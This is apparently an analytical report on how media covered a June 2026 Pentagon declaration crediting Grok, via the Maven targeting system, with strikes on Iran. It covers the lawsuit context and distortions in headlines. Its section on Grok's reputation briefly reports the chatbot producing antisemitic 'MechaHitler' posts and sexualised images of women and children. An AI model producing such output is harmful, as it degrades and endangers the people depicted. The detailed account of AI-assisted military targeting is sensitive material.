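# Press and public reaction to the Pentagon's disclosure that Grok was used in strikes on Iran

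## The war, the targeting software and the lawsuit before 15 June 2026

On 15 June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a federal court in Mississippi to dismiss a pollution lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company. It attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. In the statement, known here as the Stanley declaration, he said a government version of xAI's model Grok had played a part in US strikes on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. News outlets from the United States to Turkey, Greece and India reported the disclosure, and readers drew very different conclusions about what the software had done. Much of their disagreement stems from three matters that predate the filing, namely how the military's targeting software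 works, whose AI model it contained when the war began, and why a civil rights group was suing over gas turbines.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The US government calls its air and missile campaign Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. The White House described all the targets as legitimate military ones. News organisations reported wrecked civilian buildings. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed, by Klare's account, more than 170 people, most of them children.

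The US military used targeting software called the Maven Smart System throughout the war. It helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have hit without it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

### How the Maven Smart System works

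Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage automatically. The military had recorded more footage in Iraq and Afghanistan than its analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, took its place and built the Maven Smart System (MSS), the platform on which staff now see and use the results. CSIS estimates that MSS has roughly 80,000 users, but this is only an extrapolation from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

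MSS first takes in radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and written documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to collect such material by hand from unconnected systems, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that collecting it took 97 percent of their time and left 3 percent for analysis.

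Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in pictures, then search the imagery. When a model finds a possible target in a live video feed, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and an analyst has the job of confirming or rejecting the label. A single live map shows the results together with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.

A user can select a target on the map and ask what could hit it. An algorithm proposes available aircraft or other weapons and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to Klare, Stanley told a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026 that at this stage the software identifies the unit best placed to attack and generates a plan covering the line of attack and the munitions. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through surveillance feeds. The system can then review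 damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Stanley told the conference that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for this sequence.

The best public measure of the gain in speed comes from the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using MSS matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

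On this description, MSS is decision-support software, which sorts information or suggests options while a person makes the decision. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's rule for weapons with some autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, quoted the rule in a letter of 6 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and asked how the department decides what level is appropriate.

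Analysts disagree about how effective the human check is at wartime speed. CSIS says MSS can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its account relies largely on Palantir's documentation, official demonstrations and interviews, which cannot show how carefully officers reviewed targets in Iran. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, told the newspaper The National that approval could become "a mere formality". She is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them.

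### What a language model does inside it

Software can mark vehicles in a video without a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. LLMs learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft new ones. Palantir connects them to MSS through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool there lets users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, another gives assistants access to military data, and a third lets staff who cannot program build functions that use an LLM. An LLM also helps officials search the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies.

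Some of these uses are closer to the choice of targets. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that LLMs help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. LLMs can also take in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models and look for patterns over time. An unnamed official at the same agency gave Manson an estimate that LLMs made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

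Public evidence about Iran itself is more limited. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Klare writes that commanders can use Claude and Maven together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. Scientific American describes a more modest role, in which Claude summarises information for the department but "can't pull a trigger". These accounts are compatible, since a summary or a ranked list can influence a decision that a person then makes. But a model's availability in Maven doesn't establish how it was used in a particular strike. It might have ranked the targets, or only summarised a report that somebody read beforehand.

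### Claude and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic

When the war began, the model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir had announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Claude mainly through Palantir. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* describes a second route, through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million.

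The two sides fell out while renegotiating that contract. The Pentagon wanted the new contract to permit any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions that the department had earlier accepted, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon insisted that it would use the model lawfully and would not let a supplier set limits beyond the law. By mid-February officials were threatening to cut Anthropic off, though one of them conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

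President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the first strikes on Iran, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The military reportedly still used Claude in the attack. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires the department's vendors to remove Claude from anything they supply to it. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

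Removing Claude from Maven was slow. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (The Star, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Any successor also had to pass security reviews before it could be used on classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on other models. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

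### How xAI came in, and when

xAI had been a Pentagon supplier since July 2025, when it won a contract worth up to $200 million in the same round as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* places the awards within a general push to adopt commercial AI. A second agreement followed in December. It covered GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its three million military and civilian staff, at Impact Level 5, a security grade for sensitive but unclassified work. In xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), the company added that it would also supply models for "classified operational workloads", and gave no date.

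Hegseth, who wants an "AI-first" military, said in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would go live in the department that month and that leading models would "very soon" be on every classified network, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). In February, xAI and the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), published on 23 February, five days before the war, cited a defence official's confirmation of the agreement. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic rejected. Until then Claude had been the only model on those systems, and Axios reported that it was not yet clear whether xAI could fully replace it, or how long that would take.

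Signing an agreement does not put a model into service. Air Force Times (2026) places the 2,000 strikes mentioned in the Stanley declaration in the first four days of the war, from 28 February to about 3 March. Grok could have contributed through Maven only if technicians had installed it on a classified network and connected it to Palantir's software within days of the agreement, or had started that work well before it.

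The public record neither confirms nor rules out an early role for Grok. On 7 March Fortune wrote that Claude had "until recently" been the only model authorised in classified settings, which suggests that the Pentagon had by then authorised another but does not show that anyone was using it. Five days later Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that his company had built Anthropic's model into its products and would probably add other companies' models "in the future", according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). This is the strongest evidence against an early role, since Palantir makes Maven and Karp was speaking more than a week after the four days ended. But it was a passing remark in a television interview, and staff could have reached Grok by some other route. CSIS, writing after SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had all signed classified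 agreements, still stated that Claude had powered Maven's language tools "to date" and that it was unclear which other models, if any, would join it.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which carry secret and more highly classified material. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, but gives no starting date for any model. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), the department had already deployed SpaceX and OpenAI tools for military scenarios, but the article doesn't give a date either. Stanley's sworn statement of 15 June is therefore the first firm public evidence that Grok was running inside Maven.

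Reports conflict even on when Grok became available on unclassified military systems. In February, Axios listed it among the models available on them. In March, the Pentagon said that it "looks forward to deploying Grok" on GenAI.mil in the near future, in a statement carried by the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. Fortune (2026) did not report the release of Grok and ChatGPT for the military until 1 September.

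### Grok's reputation by the spring of 2026

Grok was already notorious when the Pentagon adopted it. Musk had marketed it as an "anti-woke" assistant that would answer questions other chatbots refused. In July 2025, after an update, it produced antisemitic and racist posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) noted that the Pentagon contract came one week later. Around the turn of the year, users of X, Musk's social network, used Grok to turn photographs of women and girls into sexualised images. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok generated about three million such images in a few days, tens of thousands of them depicting children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, British and EU regulators opened investigations, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices. Branch, who works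 for the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that federal agencies should have reassessed Grok instead of extending its use. In a letter of 15 March, Warren (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns particular to Grok. The Pentagon replied that Grok remained a competitive frontier model and xAI a "national champion".

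These episodes involve a public chatbot and image generator. They are relevant to the company's judgement and safeguards, but provide little evidence of how accurately a government version would summarise intelligence or rank targets.

### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

xAI trains and runs Grok in large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. To power one of them, Colossus 2, the company and its subsidiary MZX Tech installed 27 gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025, according to the complaint summarised in Mitchell Williams' *Citizen Suit Enforcement/Clean Air Act* (2026). They did so without an air permit. The site is half a mile from the nearest homes and a mile from an elementary school, as Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* describes it.

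The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI on 14 April 2026, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center. The NAACP's announcement (2026) said the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The plant was probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in a region that already failed national smog standards. xAI replied that its "temporary power generation units" complied with all applicable laws, according to Beecher Local's *NAACP sues xAI over air pollution near Memphis data center* (2026). Mississippi, which administers the permits, had also decided that the turbines did not need one.

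A private group could bring such a case because the Clean Air Act lets private parties ask a federal court to enforce the law against a polluter. Plaintiffs in these citizen suits must first give 60 days' notice, which the NAACP had done in February. They cannot win damages for themselves, but a court can order the polluter to comply and impose civil penalties, which go to the US Treasury. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls citizen suits a "backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act. The Justice Department's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) relies on a provision that lets the federal government join any citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".

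The NAACP asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center* (2026). It also asked the court to make xAI install the best available pollution controls and stop running the turbines until it had a permit. On 6 May it requested a preliminary injunction, which would halt the unpermitted pollution while the case was under way. The Justice Department entered the case less than six weeks later, objecting that the suit would cut off power to AI that the military was using.

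## What the court filing said and left out

On 15 June, the Justice Department's lawyers filed a short motion and a legal memorandum. They attached the Stanley declaration and a letter from Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, who warned that shutting down the turbines would disrupt the state's economy. The claim about Iran comes from the declaration. The lawyers repeated it in the memorandum, but in words that changed its meaning.

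The change was easy to miss. The Justice Department posted the memorandum online as ordinary text, but the declaration as four scanned pages that can't be searched. Anyone quoting the filing could paste the lawyers' version but had to retype Stanley's. The Debrief (2026), a science and defence news site, printed his key sentence in full. *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, gives the same wording for that sentence's main clause, so there is little doubt about what he wrote.

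### The five quoted paragraphs

Stanley was well placed to know what software the military was using. He had started the job on 7 January, seven weeks before the war, after working for Amazon's cloud business and elsewhere in the department, according to Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026). The government's lawyers quoted from paragraphs 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 of his declaration.

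In paragraph 4, Stanley argued that Grok had few substitutes. He said it was one of only four proprietary models capable of supporting national security work. He also called xAI "one of just three enterprise providers" able to sustain critical operations on Secret and Top-Secret networks, because initial certification takes enormous resources. The lawyers' shortened version named Grok, rather than xAI, as one of the three. This matters for dating Grok's arrival, because a company can be certified before anyone uses its model for real work.

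Stanley doesn't name the other models or providers in any passage that the lawyers or the press have quoted. His count of three is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May, which covered eight companies on secret and more highly classified networks. Some of the eight may have had no model of their own, or may still have been waiting for certification.

If two other providers could already do this work, the military could presumably manage without Grok. The government's best answer is in a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which the lawyers cited. Trump used it to criticise earlier administrations for fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The Pentagon had just learned how hard it was to remove Claude from Maven, so it had good reason to want more than one supplier.

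In paragraph 5, Stanley wrote that the department relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial models, known together as the Grok Gov Model, and that they have features "found in no other frontier AI model". A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. In the quoted passages, he doesn't say what those features are. Elsewhere in the declaration, he wrote that Maven uses the model for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment".

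Paragraph 6 mentions the 2,000 targets. In paragraph 8, Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". In paragraph 10, he wrote that "many tools" used by military and civilian staff would suffer severely if limits on energy or reserve computing power kept the department from deploying, refining and upgrading the model. C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, quotes a related passage in which he warned that xAI would lose capacity to train future versions. According to Middle East Eye, he added that a crisis could sharply increase demand for the model and that Colossus 2 was well placed to supply the extra computing power.

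All of this is about the future. The Iran strikes do little to support it, because Stanley doesn't claim in the quoted passages that the version of Grok inside Maven ran on Colossus 2 or on electricity from Southaven. xAI later went further than Stanley. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that in a brief of 12 October, xAI told a federal appeals court that "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function" if the NAACP won its injunction.

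The government had a stronger argument that did not depend on the 2,000 targets. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his 14 May testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee, Stanley (2026) reported that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. He also described a plan for the department to build its own computing centres on federal land and use industry's existing capacity in the meantime. If the department expects enemies to attack data centres and has not finished its own, it has an evident reason to worry about losing a large private one. In the June declaration, Stanley compared xAI's capacity to munitions production.

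### How Grok became the subject of the sentence

Stanley introduced the Iran example as one that would "further illustrate the uses of the Grok Gov Model", but he wrote that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces" to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. He returned to Grok only at the end, presenting the result as proof of the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that the Grok Gov Model had made possible.

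A workflow is a series of steps that staff carry out in the software, and "frontier" presumably refers to frontier models, so the phrase probably means the parts of Maven that use a large language model. Stanley doesn't define it in any quoted passage. The phrase also doesn't single out Grok, since Claude was a frontier model too.

In the memorandum, the Justice Department's lawyers wrote that Grok, "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems", had enabled the strikes. They replaced the subject of Stanley's sentence and began quoting him just after it, at the word "enabled". Stanley had offered the strikes as an example of how the department uses Grok. The lawyers put the example directly after his remark about features that no other model has and introduced it with "For example", suggesting that the strikes showed what only Grok could do, which nothing in his sentence supports.

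The lawyers' version is still a possible reading of what Stanley wrote. Grok may have been one of the models inside the workflows, and a busy lawyer might see no harm in naming it directly. But Stanley may also have used Maven's best-known achievement as an example of work that Grok now does there, although another model did most of it at the time. His closing words make this second reading less likely, because they would be badly misleading in a sworn statement if Grok had played no part. But they are vague enough to fit a very small part.

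A month earlier, Stanley had used the same verb in testimony to Congress, saying that the teams behind the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, which prepares and shares military data, had "enabled U.S. forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets". He did not mention Grok or xAI, but that omission is weaker evidence than it looks because he did not name Anthropic, Palantir or any other AI supplier either.

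Stanley explained the speed differently in May and June. In May he said that the best computer-vision models were useless to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens, and he credited the speed to engineers who had worked alongside troops and designed tools around the way people make decisions. In June he said Grok had made the efficiency possible. Both accounts could be true if good software design produced most of the gain and a language model added to it. But Maven had already drastically cut the staff needed for targeting in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, before the Pentagon had any contract with xAI.

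Stanley's aims also changed between May and June. In May he wanted Congress to support expanding Maven and related tools to three million users, while in June he was helping to protect xAI's power supply.

The government's wording became stronger in the autumn. In June its lawyers wrote that the NAACP threatened AI innovation that "supports" military operations. Their complaint of 23 October called it "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" those operations, and again made Grok the subject of the claim about 2,000 targets, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). xAI's brief of 12 October had dropped Maven from the sentence.

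| Date in 2026 | Document | Who or what receives the credit | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Stanley's testimony to Congress | The Maven Smart System and War Data Platform teams | More than 13,000 targets |
| 15 June | Stanley declaration | "MSS frontier workflows", with Grok credited for efficiency | 2,000 targets in 96 hours |
| 15 June | Government's memorandum | Grok, through Maven | 2,000 targets in 96 hours |
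| 12 October | xAI's appeal brief | Grok | "Targeting operations" in an unnamed current conflict |
| 23 October | Government's complaint | Grok | 2,000 targets in 96 hours |

### What the 2,000 targets were

The numbers in the declaration were three months old. The New Region's *US says struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran since Saturday* (2026) reports a 4 March video in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said US forces were "less than 100 hours into this operation". He said they had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* has the same total. A day earlier, Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, cited a Central Command fact sheet for the count after three days.

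Stanley gives no dates for his 96 hours, as Middle East Eye pointed out, but they were almost certainly the first four days of the war, because his figures match Cooper's. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which leaves about 11,000 for the last 34 days, or roughly 1,300 per 96 hours on average. US forces could have exceeded that average by half for a few days later in the war, but it would be an odd coincidence if they had then matched Cooper's totals for both targets and munitions.

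Cooper's matching figure was the total for the whole US campaign up to that point, so Stanley's 2,000 is very unlikely to be a count of strikes involving Grok, unless Grok was involved in practically all of them. Stanley seems to have taken the military's public total for the opening of the war and credited it to Maven.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is one every 2.9 minutes, and about 15 percent of the 13,000. The pace fell steeply over the four days. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They struck some 700 over the next two days, one every four minutes, and about 300 on the fourth day, one every five minutes.

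These are intervals between strikes, and do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Many staff work at once, and planners can choose a target weeks before an aircraft takes off. If ten teams had divided the 2,000 targets among themselves and worked around the clock, each would have had 29 minutes per target. A hundred teams would have had almost five hours. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were, so the pace alone cannot establish whether human review was careful.

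Stanley's measures of speed are also hard to interpret. In his May testimony he said that Maven and the data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A page later he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have been describing different steps, perhaps a single software task and the coordination of a whole strike plan, but he did not define either.

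### Whether Grok was running in time

If the 96 hours began on 28 February, Grok had very little time to contribute. Axios had reported xAI's agreement to provide Grok for classified systems only five days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes it as a deal for Grok "to start operating" on the classified network, which suggests Grok was not yet running there. More than half of the 2,000 targets were hit on the first day, and planners had probably prepared most of those first-day targets before the war began, when Claude was the model in use.

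The most damaging evidence, if it is accurate, is a Pentagon statement discussed on the website Claw Times. Around the time of Senator Warren's inquiry in March, the Pentagon reportedly said that Grok was "onboarded but not yet being used" on classified networks. Warren sent her letter on 15 March, eleven days after Cooper's announcement. If Grok was not yet in use on those networks in mid-March, it could not have helped to plan strikes through them two weeks earlier. But Claw Times is an obscure source for such an important quotation, and the argument should not rest on it alone.

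Better-known sources are also consistent with Grok not yet being in use. On 12 March, for example, Palantir's chief executive spoke of adding other models in the future. Warren's letter still referred to a "reported decision" to give xAI access to classified systems, although she may simply not have known how far the work had gone. RT cites reports that Claude was part of the system that processed outdated data before the Minab school strike on the first day of the campaign. None of this rules out Grok completely, since Maven can connect to more than one language model.

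Switching models suddenly would also have been risky. According to Scientific American, each AI model fails in its own way, and staff who had used Claude for months had learned which of its answers to double-check. With a new model, they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Commanders had reason to avoid switching in the opening hours of a war, but the president's order to stop using Claude gave them a reason to hurry.

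The main evidence on the other side is Stanley's sworn declaration, which linked the result to Grok. He ran the office responsible for the department's AI and knew that opposing lawyers would read the declaration. Some staff may have used Grok during the first four days, for a few tasks or as a trial alongside Claude.

Claude was probably the main language model in Maven during those four days, and Grok probably contributed little or nothing. The government could resolve the question by publishing the date Grok first handled a task in Maven on a classified network.

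### The two billion tokens and the missing details

Stanley did give one measure of how much the military uses language models, writing that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. C4ISRNET reports the daily total as equivalent to 1.5 billion words or up to six million pages, which works out to three words for every four tokens and about 250 words a page.

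The total is large partly because the same text is counted again each time the software sends it to the model. If an analyst asks ten separate questions about a 100-page report, and the software sends the whole report each time, the count rises by 1,000 pages. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users, well below the 80,000 that CSIS had extrapolated. Two billion tokens spread evenly among 50,000 users would be about 120 pages per person per day. The figure for those on the top-secret network is presumably higher, because not every Maven user would have access to that network.

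The number also covers all Maven users, so it does not show how much of the text went through Grok. It is for June, after a period in which the department's daily consumption of AI data had grown eightfold, according to Stanley's account to Congress. It measures only volume, so a token used in ranking targets counts the same as one used in a recruitment letter.

C4ISRNET noted that Stanley did not elaborate on what Grok did. He might have meant that it ranked targets, drafted strike plans or summarised intelligence reports, and the risk to civilians would be very different in each case. In the quoted passages, he does not give an error rate or say how often staff rejected the model's output. He calls the efficiency gain great but does not say what he compared it with. He identifies none of the 2,000 targets, so it is unclear whether the Minab school is among them.

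Stanley also does not say who approved the strikes. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* correctly notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. The declaration is evidence of neither an autonomous weapon nor careful human review. Stanley came closest to the subject in his May testimony, when he said that Maven's engineers build tools to "amplify human judgment". He was stating the tools' purpose and did not describe how an officer checked any particular target.

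Secrecy may account for much of this, since no government would publish its target lists or describe its software's weaknesses in an open court file during a conflict. But secrecy does not explain the missing dates well, because Cooper had already announced the same totals publicly in March.

### Why the government did not need the claim

The lawyers did not treat the Iran strikes as decisive in the case. After setting out the national security argument, they wrote that the government's policy reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case".

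Under the Justice Department's legal theory, a judge has no role in reviewing the government's reasons for dropping the case, so the judge would never need to ask whether Stanley's account of Iran was accurate. Federal court rules let a plaintiff drop its own lawsuit without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither. The department argued that by joining the case as a plaintiff it acquired this right over the entire suit, including the NAACP's claims. It added that Article II of the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, so a private group could not pursue penalties owed to the Treasury when the government objected.

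The declaration could still be useful elsewhere in the case. The court had scheduled a hearing for 24 August on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. Judges normally consider the public interest when deciding such requests, and a claim of military need carries weight on that question. In October, xAI similarly cited declarations from the lower court as proof that the military relied on Grok when it urged the appeals court to pause the lawsuit.

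Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case in October but rejected its claim that it could end the lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

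## How the first reports changed the claim, 16 to 22 June 2026

The first journalists to report the filing treated it as news about a power plant. Wired published the earliest known article, Taft's (2026) *DOJ Lawyers Argue xAI Is ‘Vital’ for National Security in NAACP Lawsuit*, on 15 June, the day of the filing. Taft opened with the government's attempt to end the pollution case and gave the Iran strikes one sentence near the middle. Within two days, The Independent and The Hill ran headlines saying that the Pentagon had used Grok to fire or launch thousands of missiles.

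### Reports that led with the turbines

Taft reported that the Southern Environmental Law Center had obtained emails between xAI and state regulators showing 57 turbines running without permits in mid-May, against the 27 in the NAACP's complaint. The law centre put the resulting rise in nitrogen oxide emissions since April at 111 percent. On Iran, Taft wrote only that the military had used Grok "as part of recent strikes". The article's subheading also mentioned the war, according to PulseAugur's automated news summary, *DOJ backs xAI, citing national security in turbine lawsuit*.

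At 6:25 the next morning, Eastern time, the energy and environment publication E&E News published *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* (Kanu, 2026), which reported that the military had used Grok "to aid in the deployment" of the munitions. *DOJ Urges Court To Drop Suit Against Elon Musk's Colossus Data Center*, in the property-industry publication Bisnow, later credited Politico with the first report. Politico owns E&E News, so this may refer to Kanu's article, though that came out after Wired's.

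According to Bisnow, this was the first reported case of federal agencies intervening on national security grounds to help a particular data centre, which was also a good reason to lead with the turbines. The Justice Department's legal argument was newsworthy too. Ann Carlson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the department was claiming it could dismiss such a lawsuit "on any ground and all grounds".

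Other reports of 16 June also put the lawsuit first and the claim about Iran later. Kolodny's report for the business channel CNBC, *DOJ assists Musk’s xAI in NAACP air pollution suit* (2026), began with the Justice Department's help for Musk and quoted the department's claim about Iran further down. Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) covered residents' noise complaints, the state's permits and Governor Reeves's letter before mentioning that the military had used Grok in "recent attacks". Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit* was more cautious than the opinion piece the site ran later. It described Grok as "allegedly used" in the campaign and as "assisting" American forces.

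The Associated Press left out the strikes. The version of its report that ABC News posted at 6:04 p.m., *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (Daly and Condon, 2026), mentioned the US military's need for the data centre but not Iran. The AP supplies newspapers and broadcasters around the world, so many people probably first read about the filing without learning of the 2,000 targets.

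### When the strikes became the story

Some writers had already reversed the order by that evening. *The Pentagon Used xAI's Grok to Help Bomb Iran* (2026), from the AI security newsletter Control Plane, is dated 16 June but gives no time of day. RT stated in its headline that Grok helped to fire 2,000 missiles, and a copy of the article is timestamped at the equivalent of 2:51 p.m. Eastern.

The Independent, a British news site, published two very different accounts of the filing. *Trump’s DOJ defends Musk’s ‘Colossus’ data center* (2026) is about pollution and doesn't discuss the Iran strikes. The reading list at the bottom of a syndicated copy, timed at 4:49 p.m. Eastern on 16 June, already includes a second headline about the Pentagon using Grok "to fire missiles at Iran", so that article was probably online by late afternoon. The Independent later published a fuller version as *Pentagon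 used Elon Musk’s Grok AI to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*.

The French news agency AFP sent its report shortly after 10 p.m. Eastern. Oman Observer (2026) published it at 6:06 the next morning, local time, as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, and Space War carries the full text under the same title. The Hill, a Washington political news site, followed on 17 June with Fields (2026), *Pentagon AI chief*, whose full headline said the military had "used" the chatbot "to launch thousands of missiles at Iran".

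The technology site Futurism wrongly credited The Independent with breaking the story, since Wired had reported the strikes a day earlier. The Independent itself claimed only that this was apparently the first time an official had explicitly confirmed Grok's use in the bombing, which seems to be correct. It was also among the first outlets to put the bombing in a headline. RT may have done so a little earlier, and the two headlines are similar enough that one may have influenced the other, but the surviving publication times are too imprecise to show which.

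### Eight versions of one sentence

The table compares eight reports with the Stanley declaration, in which Stanley credited Maven's workflows with the strikes and Grok with greater efficiency. A "yes" means the report's wording fits what Stanley wrote, whether or not he was right about Grok's role in the first four days.

| Outlet | Date in June 2026 | Wording | Does the declaration support it? |
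|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 15 | Model used "as part of recent strikes" | Yes |
| E&E News (Kanu) | 16 | Grok used "to aid in the deployment" of munitions | Yes, loosely |
| CNBC (Kolodny) | 16 | Military Grok "enabled U.S. forces to deploy" munitions | No, but it is what the Justice Department wrote |
| The Independent | 16 | Grok used "to fire 2,000 missiles" | No |
| AFP, in Space War | 16 | Grok "was used in strikes" | Yes |
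| The Hill (Fields) | 17 | Grok "used to launch thousands of missiles" | No |
| eWeek | 17 | Grok "helped direct 2,000 US strikes" | Only in part, as he did not tie Grok to each strike |
| Military Times, in C4ISRNET | 22 | Grok used "to help deploy" munitions | Yes, loosely |

The claim changed in three ways between the declaration and the strongest headlines. Journalists were responsible for only some of this.

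The Justice Department's lawyers had already referred to Grok instead of the workflows. The Independent and The Hill then called Grok a "chatbot", the form in which most people know it from X. Control Plane ignored the difference between the public and government models and wrote of "the same Grok that posts on X". The word "chatbot" has some basis, because the government model descends from the public one, but it could lead readers to imagine officers consulting the program that had called itself "MechaHitler" a year before.

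Reports changed "munitions" to "missiles". A munition can also be a bomb, a shell or an attack drone, and Stanley did not say how many of the 2,000 were missiles. This mistake matters less than the others, since a bomb can be just as deadly. Stanley also wrote that forces had "deployed" munitions "to" targets, and headline writers understandably replaced this oddly bureaucratic wording with "fire" and "launch".

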